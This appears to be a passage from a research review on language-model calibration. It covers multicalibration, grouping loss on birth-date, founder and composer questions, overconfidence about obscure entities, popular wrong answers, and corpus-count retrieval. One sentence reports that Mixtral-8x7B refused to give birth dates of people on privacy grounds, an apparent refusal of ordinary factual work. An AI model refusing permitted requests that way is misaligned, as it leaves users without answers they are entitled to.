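Li and colleagues also used the curves to choose a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of answers should be correct. For LLaMA-65B on MMLU, the predicted curve met this target on 89% of mixtures, compared with 59% for a single curve, but it kept only 39% of the correct answers, compared with 51% for the single curve. Part of the success came from penalizing overestimates more than underestimates during training. For PaLM 2 Large, the success rate fell from 85% to 68% when both were penalized equally.

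### Calibration within every group at once

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group of a chosen family at once. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the family of groups, then for every group $g$ in it and every confidence level $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{question in } g) = p.$$

The groups can overlap, so a question may count as both "mathematics" and "high-school level", and the model's confidence then has to be reliable for both groups. Ordinary calibration is the case of a single group that contains every question.

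Researchers first used multicalibration on tables of data, where columns such as sex or race often defined the groups. Prompts have no such columns, so *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* creates groups by clustering prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It also creates groups by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics.

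The correction then runs in rounds. Each round finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, giving more weight to larger sets of answers, and sets the confidence of those answers to their actual accuracy. This can disturb another group that shares some of the answers, so the search starts again. Every round lowers the Brier score, so the process must eventually stop.

When a set contains only a few answers, the correction may fit chance variation. The study tested this on MMLU with four models, three of them post-trained, and measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "True" when judging its own answer. With clusters as the groups, the basic procedure had an average Brier score of 0.252, worse than the 0.230 of ordinary binning, which ignores groups. An improved procedure, which corrects larger sets of answers and stops when further corrections no longer help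 on separate questions, scored 0.225.

Even the improved multicalibration procedure was only slightly better than a simple correction. Across 16 MMLU topics, the squared calibration error averaged 0.091 with no correction, 0.027 with a two-parameter rescaling that ignored groups, and 0.023 with multicalibration. Multicalibration did better than the rescaling on all 16 topics, but most of the original error was evidently common to the topics.

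Manggala and colleagues' method, QA-calibration, uses groups that do not overlap. A small language model turns each question and answer into an embedding, and a tree divides the embeddings into groups, each with its own correction. One version first fits a logistic regression that pulls the estimates for groups with little data toward the overall average. On MMLU, this version reduced the average error within groups from 0.53–0.64 to 0.15–0.18, while ordinary binning left it at 0.35–0.39. The models stated their own confidence. The results list the models as Mistral and Gemma, which could mean either base or post-trained versions.

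Manggala and colleagues also calculate how much data their method needs to guarantee, with high probability, an error below 0.1 in every region and at every confidence level. Each bin needs about 400 labelled questions in a set of 5,000, and about 500 in a set of 20,000. The average MMLU subject has too few questions for one bin. The same guarantee for rare facts would require far more questions than most existing tests of rare facts contain.

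Errors can also cancel inside a group. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example from Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model that writes out its reasoning. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct and multicalibrated the estimates by topic. For computer-security questions with estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, the average estimate was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was 50% when the model's reasoning included several plausible answers, and 91% otherwise. These percentages imply 34 answers in the first set and 53 in the second. A difference this large is unlikely to be luck, although the researchers chose the example to illustrate their point.

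Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by a further 11% on MMLU but only 4.5% on PopQA, which includes many obscure entities. Correcting by topic lowered the PopQA score much more, from 0.148 to 0.114. The reasoning groups may have helped less on PopQA because a model's written reasoning shows little about whether it has recalled a simple fact correctly.

### Finding groups that have no names

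All these methods need someone to choose the groups, or at least a rule for making them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar avoided both by learning a map for each base model that places similarly miscalibrated questions close together. They took the model's embedding of each question from its last layer at the last token, then trained a small neural network to rearrange these embeddings.

Where the map mixes questions on which the model is overconfident with questions on which it is underconfident, the average error among neighbours is close to zero. Training moves questions around to push these averages as far from zero as possible, which separates the two kinds. A penalty discourages very small neighbourhoods, because training could otherwise give each question its own.

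Rearranging the embeddings with the learned map helps find poorly calibrated regions. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar averaged over neighbours in the original embeddings, they mostly found similar overconfidence everywhere. This simpler method found a region with worse calibration than the whole test set in 58% of model-benchmark pairs, compared with 80% for the learned map.

A search through so many possible groups can easily find patterns that arise by chance. To check, the researchers shuffled the correct labels in the training and validation data and repeated the search 20 times for each of six pairings. For the base model Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, calibration error in the worse region exceeded the error over all questions by 0.124 before shuffling and by an average of 0.025 after. This difference is much stronger evidence than the subject ECEs that a base model's calibration on MMLU varies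 with the kind of question.

The check was less reassuring for Qwen3-8B on human preferences between chatbot replies. The excess was 0.135 with the real labels and 0.063 with shuffled labels, and the latter is slightly above the 0.06 threshold the researchers used to identify pairings with a clear gap. Luck may therefore explain part of the gap in some of the pairings they did not check.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam based on MMLU, Qwen3-8B's overconfident and underconfident regions each contained a mixture of subjects, so comparing subjects would miss some of the miscalibration. Researchers could test whether rarity helps to separate the regions by repeating the search on a base model with public training text and comparing how many relevant training documents there are for the questions in each region.

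In several of the model families, differences in calibration between regions grew with model size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest this may be because larger models improve more in some domains than in others.

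## Birth dates of famous and obscure people

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, grouped about 29,000 questions on people, businesses and music by how well known their subjects are, which none of the MMLU studies did. They compared confidence with accuracy on the same answers. All the models they tested were post-trained.

### Questions from a knowledge base

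Chen and colleagues took their facts from YAGO, a public knowledge base that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Albert Einstein, birth date, 14 March 1879). They used 10,000 people with their birth dates, 10,000 businesses with their founders, and 9,419 pieces of music with their composers. They chose these relations partly because each subject has few correct answers, so YAGO probably lists them all. A template turned each fact into a question, and for birth dates the model only had to give the year.

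They measured popularity by backlinks, the number of times other Wikipedia pages link to the subject's page. For people, the data also include nationality.

Their better measure of confidence was SelfCheckGPT, an existing method based on agreement among sampled answers. The model answers a question once, then answers it several more times. A separate network, trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, estimates the probability that each extra answer contradicts the original. Confidence is one minus the average of these probabilities. If four extra answers have contradiction probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.3 and the confidence is 0.70. The score depends partly on the separate network, so that network could cause some of any miscalibration.

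They also tried stated confidence, asking the model for several guesses with a probability for each and keeping the one it rated most probable. This worked very badly. On birth dates, Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI, had a Brier score of about 0.75. A model that was completely sure of every answer and got a quarter of them right would have the same score.

Because one person can have several names, Chen and colleagues used another network to decide whether each answer matched YAGO. They checked 50 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, which could matter for obscure people if few of the answers about them are right.

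### Popularity and nationality

Chen and colleagues used SelfCheckGPT to estimate Mistral-7B's confidence in the birth dates of about 5,000 people, and the overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal. When they drew separate curves by popularity, calibration was worse for obscure people than for famous ones. The differences between nationalities were larger, with satisfactory calibration for Americans and French people and very poor calibration for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

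To find the direction of the errors, the researchers pooled the three relations and divided the answers in each confidence bin into eight groups by the subject's popularity. The more popular groups tended to lie above the model's overall calibration curve, and the less popular ones below it. At the same confidence, answers about obscure subjects were right less often, so the model's confidence did not fall enough to account for rarity.

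These models were more overconfident about obscure people than about popular ones, and they may have been overconfident about both. The overall calibration curve was mostly below the diagonal, so a group above that curve could still be overconfident. On the pooled questions, only 20% of Mistral-7B's answers were right where its confidence was around 0.50.

Pooling the relations could explain part of the popularity gap. Mistral-7B was much worse calibrated on founders than on birth dates, and if businesses tend to have fewer backlinks than people, the less popular groups would contain more questions about founders. The separate curves for birth dates avoid this problem and also show worse calibration for obscure people. But Chen and colleagues don't report the error for each popularity group, so it is hard to say how large the effect is.

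The gap between nationalities is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues do not compare Indian and American people with similar numbers of backlinks, so the gap may partly reflect differences in popularity. The questions were also in English, while much of the text about some of these people may be in other languages.

Shared names are another possible cause. The template gives only a person's name, and many Chinese names become identical when written without characters or tone marks. A model could repeatedly give the birth year of a better-known person with the same name, which would count as a high-confidence error. Adding each person's occupation to the question would show how much of the gap comes from shared names.

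Results also differ across other groupings. On a separate set of questions about birthplaces, Mistral-7B did better on men than on women. Liu and Wu (2025), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied confidence in individual claims in biographies written by language models. Standard methods did well over the whole set of biographies, but their guarantees failed within demographic groups.

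### Splitting the Brier score

Because separate curves depend on the choice of groups, Chen and colleagues also estimated grouping loss, the source of the higher Brier score in the 1,000-answer example. The term comes from a way of splitting scores such as the Brier score that Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, developed. For the Brier score it is

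$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

Here $S$ is the confidence in an answer, and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. $C$ is the accuracy of all answers with that confidence, and $Q$ is the true chance that this particular answer is right. Calibration loss measures how far $S$ is from $C$. Grouping loss measures how much $Q$ varies around $C$, and irreducible loss is what would remain if $S$ always equaled $Q$.

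In the 1,000-answer example, calibration loss is zero. The true chances differ from the shared confidence by 0.075 on common questions and 0.30 on rare ones, which gives a grouping loss of

$$0.8 \times 0.075^2 + 0.2 \times 0.30^2 = 0.0045 + 0.0180 = 0.0225.$$

The rare questions are a fifth of the total but contribute four fifths of the grouping loss. The grouping loss and the irreducible loss of 0.1875 add up to the Brier score of 0.21.

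A given answer about Einstein's birth year is either right or wrong. Someone who knew everything about the question and the model would put the true chance that the answer is correct at 0 or 1, and irreducible loss would be zero. In practice, $Q$ has to mean the model's accuracy on similar questions, so the measured grouping loss depends on which questions count as similar.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, showed how to estimate a lower bound on grouping loss. They divide the answers at each confidence level into groups and measure how much accuracy varies between them. This method misses variation within a group. If accuracy in the 1,000-answer example were 0.70 for half of the rare questions and 0.10 for the other half, the grouping loss would be 0.0405, but dividing the answers into common and rare would still give a lower bound of only 0.0225.

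A decision tree forms the groups. It uses the network's embedding of each input to split the inputs in two repeatedly, each time choosing the split that best predicts which answers are right. The researchers fit the tree on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another, so that chance patterns do not count. They also subtract the inflation that arises because small groups differ in accuracy by luck and because a wide confidence bin mixes answers whose accuracy should differ anyway.

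They used the method on BART, a text model they had fine-tuned to recognize five topics. They found no evidence of grouping loss on those topics but did find it on five topics not included in the fine-tuning. Image classifiers had little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs, but many had a substantial amount on paintings, toys and origami. If language models behave similarly, an overall calibration curve would be least informative about unfamiliar material.

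### A separate correction for each group

A single correction to confidence does not remove grouping loss, so Chen and colleagues used a decision tree on the language model's top-layer embeddings to divide the questions into eight groups, then fitted a separate isotonic regression to each group. Two answers with the same original confidence can therefore have different corrected confidences. The method is simpler than multicalibration because the groups do not overlap.

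The table gives their results for Mistral-7B on composers, with confidence from SelfCheckGPT.

| Correction | Brier score × 100 | Calibration loss × 100 | Grouping loss × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.17 | 3.84 | 0.95 |
| One isotonic regression | 20.27 | 0.18 | 1.14 |
| One isotonic regression per group | 18.98 | 0.13 | 0.0 |

Dividing these figures by 200 rather than 100 puts them on the same scale as the 1,000-answer example. Some of the other Brier scores that Chen and colleagues report are above 100, which is possible only if they add the squared errors for "right" and "wrong" and so count each error twice. On this scale, the Brier score falls from 0.121 to 0.101 and then to 0.095, and the original grouping loss is 0.005, about a fifth of the 0.0225 in the example.

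Ordinary calibration provided three quarters of the total improvement in the Brier score, and the separate corrections provided the rest. Grouping loss rose slightly after ordinary calibration, from 0.95 to 1.14. This may be because isotonic regression often maps a range of confidence levels to the same value, which mixes answers that the original scores had separated. The increase is small, so it could also be estimation error.

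Chen and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model, confidence measure and relation. The separate corrections gave a lower Brier score than ordinary calibration in all 17, though often only slightly. The largest improvements were on composers. The score fell from 34.10 to 26.61 for Mistral-7B with stated confidence, and from 33.94 to 27.06 for LLaMA-7B with SelfCheckGPT.

A few groups are enough to capture most of the benefit. In a further test of LLaMA-13B on composers, the Brier score fell from 30.62 with one correction to 26.52 with two groups, 26.01 with eight and 25.90 with 64. Chen and colleagues do not describe which questions went into each of the two groups. Their main results list 33.78 for the same model and relation with eight groups, and they do not explain the difference, so small improvements deserve some caution.

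The tree did not use popularity or nationality as inputs, yet the separate corrections moved the curves for different popularity and nationality groups closer to the diagonal. Missing information therefore cannot explain all of the overconfidence about obscure people, because the embeddings contained information that helped predict errors that the confidence scores did not reflect. That information may have been about rarity, but it could also have been the apparent nationality of a name or some other feature correlated with obscurity.

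### How much of the error is grouping loss

Before any correction, the measured grouping loss was at most a quarter of the calibration loss, and usually far less. For LLaMA-7B with SelfCheckGPT on birth dates, for example, grouping loss was 0.28 and calibration loss was 33.56. Most of the error was overconfidence that a single correction could remove. After that correction, grouping loss exceeded calibration loss in 13 of the 17 combinations, although both were generally small compared with the remaining Brier score.

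Mistral-7B's calibration curves on birth dates were very poor for Indian and Chinese people, but its measured grouping loss was only 0.21, or about 0.001 on the scale of the 1,000-answer example. Separate corrections lowered the Brier score only slightly, from 10.25 to 10.21.

One explanation is that the tree's groups did not match nationality, and the lower bound omits grouping loss within a group. Another is that grouping loss is an average over all answers, so a small group has little effect on it. If 50 of 5,000 people had an accuracy 32 points below the average for their confidence level, they would contribute 0.01 × 0.32², or about 0.001. Like a low ECE, a low estimate therefore does not rule out large errors about a small group of people.

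The size of the grouping loss also doesn't determine how much harm it does. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) analyzes decisions that depend on whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose that in the 1,000-answer example, a user gains one point for using a right answer, loses one for using a wrong answer, and gets zero for ignoring an answer. An answer is then worth using if its chance of being right is above 50%. A user who sees 0.70 on every answer uses all of them and gains 700 − 300 = 400 points. Ignoring the 200 answers about rare entities would give 620 − 180 = 440 points.

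No rule based only on the model's confidence can recover those 40 points. But if the user lost nine points for each wrong answer, the threshold would be 90%, and the user should ignore every answer, whether the question was common or rare. The grouping loss would be the same but would not lower the user's score. Grouping loss matters most when the threshold falls between the accuracy on common questions and the accuracy on rare ones.

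The separate corrections did not help with open-ended questions. With LLaMA-13B and SelfCheckGPT, they did slightly better than ordinary calibration on two sets of short factual questions, SciQ and TriviaQA. But on TruthfulQA, which includes questions such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, the Brier score worsened from 38.90 with ordinary calibration to 41.36 with separate corrections. On a set of medical questions, it worsened from 29.62 to 32.58.

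Calibration loss was higher with separate corrections on all four of these sets. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method suits questions about entities, but small samples may also be part of the reason. Each set has only about 800 to 1,000 questions. If half were available for fitting, as in the main experiments, each of the eight groups would have had 50 or 60, compared with about 600 for the YAGO relations. With so few questions, the regressions could have been fitting noise. Rare facts pose the same difficulty, since there may be few labelled questions about any one kind of obscure subject.

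The YAGO results cannot show whether base models are also more overconfident about obscure people. Post-training affected even which questions a model would answer. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from Mistral AI, refused to give birth dates on privacy grounds, so it has no results for that relation. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) used improved estimators on questions whose answers are inherently uncertain, and found that grouping loss falls as language models get larger. Instruction tuning reduces grouping loss according to the version of the abstract in the conference proceedings, but increases it according to the version on the conference website.

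## Wrong answers that are more popular than the right one

A model that confuses an obscure person with a better-known namesake gives an answer that is true of the namesake. In *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025), later revised as *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues looked for a more general version of this error. They compared the popularity of wrong answers with the popularity of the right ones and with the model's confidence.

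### Films, songs and basketball players

The questions came from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and asked for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. All six models were post-trained.

Ni and colleagues measured the popularity of the entity in the question and the entity in the model's answer by counting the Wikipedia language editions that cover each one. They also measured co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both entities. A famous film and a famous director can have a co-occurrence of zero if they are unrelated.

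Confidence in this study is the average of the answer's token probabilities, which is usually higher than their product. Suppose a model gives the first token of a director's name a probability of 0.30, and the next two 0.95 and 0.99 because few other names begin that way. The average is 0.75, but the probability of the whole name is 0.28. Some of the overconfidence below may come from using the average. Famous names are probably also easier to complete, so the average could rise with popularity even if the model were no surer which person to name.

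| Accuracy / confidence (%) | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 72 / 90 | 36 / 79 | 13 / 60 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 40 / 82 | 26 / 78 | 10 / 75 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 21 / 75 | 12 / 79 | 4 / 79 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 47 / 88 | 25 / 87 | 7 / 82 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 44 / 88 | 19 / 84 | 8 / 80 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 94 / 99 | 72 / 95 | 35 / 79 |

Every model was overconfident on every set, and larger models were not reliably less so. On songs, confidence exceeded accuracy by 67 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 62 for the middle one and 66 for the largest.

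Accuracy rose faster than confidence as the question's entity became more popular, so the models were most overconfident about obscure entities. Ni and colleagues suggest that a familiar question can itself raise confidence, even when the model does not know the answer. They note that question popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and question set. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome cannot be high when nearly all the answers are right. For ChatGPT on films, the correlation between popularity and accuracy could not have exceeded about 0.39 even if the model had failed on exactly the least popular films.

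### How popular the wrong answers were

For the five models other than ChatGPT, between 44% and 64% of wrong answers about films and songs named someone more popular than the right person. For questions about basketball players, 69% to 79% of wrong answers named a city more popular than the right one.

The figures for films and songs are close to chance. If a model named a random director whenever it was wrong, that director would be more popular than the right one about half the time, and somewhat more often if the model mostly failed on films by obscure directors. The basketball figures are well above half, but that alone does not show overconfidence, since a large city is the best guess for a model with no information about a player.

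The wrong answers were also not especially popular in absolute terms. When ChatGPT was wrong about who directed a film, the directors it named had a median of 5 language editions, compared with 27 when it was right. The other five models showed the same pattern on films, but less strongly.

Co-occurrence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. For questions about films, the median co-occurrence was 9 to 24 documents for right answers, depending on the model, and 0 to 2 for wrong ones. So a typical wrong answer named a director who rarely appears with the film in Wikipedia documents.

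### How a rare question can produce a confident mistake

Suppose an obscure film shares most of its title with a famous one. The training text may link the famous title to its director thousands of times, and the obscure title to its own director only five times. When asked who directed the obscure film, the model may then give the famous film's director a probability of 0.80, because that association is much stronger. Training would correct this error only when the obscure film came up, which seldom happens. If the film were better documented, the correct association would be strong enough to prevent the error.

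As this account predicts, confidence was usually higher for wrong answers that were more popular or appeared more often with the question's entity. Basketball was an exception to the link with popularity. In the paper's first version, confidence correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.08) with the popularity of the true birthplace, perhaps because models have learned most city names well.

But popular answers may also be right more often, so a better test compares right and wrong answers given with similar confidence. If popularity inflated confidence, the wrong answers would name more popular entities. Ni and colleagues report this comparison for the open models, with answers divided into quarters by confidence. On films, wrong answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2 were more popular by about 6 to 13 language editions in seven of eight comparisons. The three Qwen2.5 models showed little difference. On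 basketball, right answers named more popular cities than wrong ones did for the two models with enough right answers to compare.

Co-occurrence gave a clearer result. At similar confidence, right answers about films appeared with the film in 10 to 16 more documents, on average, than wrong answers did. The models' confidence evidently did not fall enough when the link between film and director was weak or missing.

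On film questions, only 5% to 10% of wrong directors, depending on the model, appeared with the film more often than the right one. If strong false associations caused the other errors, they must have come from something that co-occurrence counts miss, such as a similar title. On questions about basketball players' birthplaces, 33% to 47% of wrong cities appeared with the player more often than the right one. A player's article may mention his team's city many times and his birthplace once, so these questions best fit the explanation that strong false associations cause errors, even though confidence tracked popularity least on them.

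Their results on film popularity give mixed evidence for competition between associations. Among films with similar co-occurrence counts, models were more accurate when the right director accounted for a larger share of the film's overall popularity, which suggests competition. But when co-occurrence and the director's popularity were held constant, partial correlations showed higher accuracy for more popular films, the opposite of what competition would predict. Co-occurrence itself may explain the first result, since the counts may still have varied enough within each group of films to affect accuracy.

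### Adding popularity to the confidence score

Ni and colleagues then tried to correct the models' confidence. They trained a small neural network to use the model's confidence and the popularity measures to predict whether an answer was right. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. When a model got fewer than 25% or more than 75% of a set right, they discarded answers until half were right and half wrong.

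With all three measures, average confidence on wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Most of this improvement did not depend on popularity. The same network given only the model's confidence reached an ECE of 0.052. Isotonic regression reached an ECE of 0.038 and lowered average confidence on wrong answers to 0.305.

| Correction | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
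|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.839 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.156 | 0.837 |
| Network, confidence only | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 |
| Network, confidence and co-occurrence | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 |

Co-occurrence helped the network separate right answers from wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. It also lowered the Brier score while leaving ECE almost unchanged, as removing grouping loss does. On the original mix of right and wrong answers, the Brier score fell from 0.103 to 0.081. That drop is over four times the grouping loss that Chen and colleagues measured for Mistral-7B on composers, although their figure was a lower bound.

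The gain may come more from looking up the answer than from rarity. Wikipedia usually names a film's director in the film's article, so a correct answer will nearly always co-occur with the film, while a random wrong name usually won't. Co-occurrence alone correctly classified 88% of film answers as right or wrong, compared with 82% for confidence alone. On basketball, where a player's article may mention many cities, co-occurrence classified only 62% correctly, compared with 69% for confidence.

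Two further results are consistent with this explanation. Averaged over all three sets, the share of answers identified correctly rose from 77.1% to 82.6% with Wikipedia counts, but only to 78.2% when the models estimated co-occurrence themselves. Counts of shared documents also mean different things for directors and birthplaces, and when the researchers trained the network on one kind of question and tested it on another, adding co-occurrence raised AUROC by only 0.017 and made ECE slightly worse.

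### Famous wrong options in multiple-choice tests

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (August 2026), Abdallah, Ali and colleagues tested 22 open models, some base and some post-trained. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter of the option it chose. As the chosen option became more popular, accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.03, while confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59.

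The test had 12,210 questions with four options each. GPT-4o supplied 20 wrong answers per question, and the researchers chose three of them, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. One version of the test used random wrong answers. Another, the "popular trap", used the three most popular, all of them more popular than the right answer.

This design largely explains the collapse in accuracy. The researchers divided each option's popularity by that of the most popular option in the same question, so the top option always scores 1. In the popular trap, the right answer is the least popular option, so it can score above 0.7 only if all four options do. A program that chose at random would also be wrong almost every time it picked an option scoring above 0.7.

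In their detailed figures for the popular trap on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, accuracy did not fall steadily as the chosen option's popularity rose either. It was 0.46 for popularity of at most 0.3, 0.57 between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.04 above 0.7.

Abdallah and colleagues also measured bias as the correlation between choosing a popular option and being right, though a random guesser would look strongly biased by this measure. On another dataset, EntityQuestions, the correlation was −0.92 for Falcon-7B, which got 27% of the popular-trap questions right, barely better than guessing. It was −0.75 for Phi-4, which got 73% right.

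A fairer test is whether popular wrong options lower a model's accuracy on the same questions. Averaged over the 22 models and four question sets, accuracy was 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% with popular ones and 43.3% with options less popular than the right answer. The last version used random options when there were not enough unpopular ones, which dilutes the comparison. Popular options may also be easier to rule out, as Abdallah and colleagues suggest, which could hide some tendency to choose famous names.

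Popular options did not increase overconfidence on EntityQuestions, the largest of the sets, for any of these four models.

| Model | Type | Accuracy / confidence, random options (%) | Accuracy / confidence, popular options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | Base | 45.0 / 39.1 | 48.2 / 40.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Base | 47.3 / 48.9 | 50.5 / 49.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | Post-trained | 52.9 / 78.7 | 61.4 / 81.7 |
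| Gemma 2 9B | Post-trained | 32.7 / 82.5 | 38.0 / 82.6 |

The DeepSeek base model was underconfident on average in both versions, and Llama 2's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The post-trained models were overconfident in both.

The study found some evidence that models favor famous options. In a version where "None of the above" was correct, the models chose it 11% of the time. They chose the one famous wrong option 34% of the time and each of the two obscure ones about 27% of the time. Some stronger post-trained models also did worse when the wrong options were popular. On MuSiQue, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 65.1% with random options to 58.7% with popular ones, and o1-mini's fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. The study could not compare these models' confidence with their accuracy because it had no token probabilities for them.

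A proposed remedy lowers the probability of popular options. On questions where every wrong option is more popular than the right one, it raised accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%, but always choosing the least popular option would score 100% on those questions. When the wrong options were chosen at random, the remedy raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

### Common words in base models

Earlier work found a preference for common answers in base models, so post-training cannot be its only source. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3. The models often completed a fact with "America" when the correct answer was a rare entity.

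The same preference appeared when the models sorted texts into 14 topics. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally common in the test. The correlation between how often a label appears in text and how often the model chose it was 0.67. With only 14 labels, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the preference by replacing the question's content with a meaningless string. For a question about birthplace, the prompt became "N/A was born in", and the probabilities showed which places the model favoured without any information about the person. Dividing the original probabilities by these removes much of the preference, and the method raised accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks. The paper did not test whether confidence matched accuracy, despite its title.

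Co-occurrence has a similar effect on models trained to fill in hidden words rather than to predict the next token. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites work by Elazar and colleagues that linked these models' answers to how often the answer and the words of the prompt appear together. Other work it cites found that these models guess a person's nationality by which country their name is common in, which would fail for someone whose name is unusual in their own country.

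*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that when existing models were trained further on text containing new facts, they tended to learn which words appear together instead of the relationship between them. This was enough to answer simple questions but not to reason with the facts. Text that only implied a relationship worked better, because word co-occurrence could not supply the answer. A model that has learned mainly which names appear together has little basis for telling a film's director from its star.

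### Corpus counts in place of confidence

If a model's confidence does not reflect how well the training text supports an answer, a system could check the text directly. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *QuCo-RAG*, a system that uses counts from a training corpus to decide when a model should search Wikipedia. They tested it mainly on post-trained OLMo 2 models, whose four trillion tokens of pretraining text are public.

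QuCo-RAG first counts how often the entities in a question appear in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it searches before the model starts to answer. As the model writes, a small language model extracts the claims in each sentence, such as a claim that one person is another's mother. If the two names never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus, the system searches again and the model rewrites the sentence.

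One test question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's title was rare, so the system ran a search, and the model correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then gave a made-up name for his mother, "Anna Żuławski". That name never appeared near his in the corpus, so the system searched for his mother, and the model gave the correct answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

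On 1,000 questions that require several facts, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model got 32.7% exactly right with QuCo-RAG, compared with 20.1% without searching and 25.3% with the best system that used the model's internal signals to decide when to search. Counts from OLMo 2's corpus also helped models whose training text is undisclosed, raising GPT-5-chat's score on the same questions from 50.1% to 59.7%.

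For entities that appeared at most 10 times in the corpus, QuCo-RAG improved accuracy by 10 to 17 points over not searching. Two systems guided by the model's token probabilities did search but barely improved accuracy. Min and colleagues suggest that the model's internal signals show too little uncertainty about rare entities. Poor search queries could also explain the failure. In the *Polish-Russian War* example, both systems searched for the wrong director's name, while QuCo-RAG leaves the suspect name out of its query. A fair comparison of confidence with corpus counts would use the same queries for both.

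QuCo-RAG's check would miss many errors like those on basketball players, where the text often mentions the wrong city with the player. It can also raise false alarms when the corpus uses another form of a name, such as "NYC" for "New York City". QuCo-RAG decides only whether to search, so it gives no probability to compare with accuracy.

The evidence that popularity causes overconfidence is correlational, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. They could not see the training text of the models they tested, and popular entities differ from obscure ones in many other ways. Abdallah and colleagues varied the popularity of the options, but changing an option also changes how plausible it is. A causal test would train models on texts that vary how often the wrong name appears but state the true fact the same number of times.

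## Base models that stay calibrated on hard factual questions

The studies of birth dates, films and songs tested only post-trained models, so the overconfidence they found may come from post-training. The strongest evidence that base models are not overconfident in general is *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 28 base models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all were well calibrated when they answered directly, both on ordinary trivia and on questions chosen because other models had failed to answer them correctly.

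### Fifty answers to each question

The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, using a prompt that began with five solved questions from the same test. A second language model reduced each answer to its core, so that "It's Paris" became "Paris", and grouped answers with the same meaning. Confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model is right if that group matches the reference answer. If 35 samples mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.70.

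A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence in its most common answer matches its accuracy, with answers grouped by meaning so that different wordings count as the same answer. The measure doesn't cover the less common answers, which a user who asks once will sometimes get.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that averages over nearby confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence had low calibration error on all four sets, and this error was unrelated to accuracy. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

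The lack of a link with accuracy matters because a weak model has more room to be overconfident. A model that got 10% of the questions right and gave the same answer to each question in all 50 samples would have a calibration error of 0.90. The weaker base models avoided this because their answers varied across samples on questions they could not answer.

### Why pretraining might remove miscalibration

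Suppose a base model has confidence 0.70 on a set of questions but gets only 40% of them right. A simple change would improve its predictions. Whenever its confidence is 0.70, it could multiply the probability of every wording of its leading answer by 0.29, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. Its confidence would fall to 0.40.

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The change above would lower the loss by an average of

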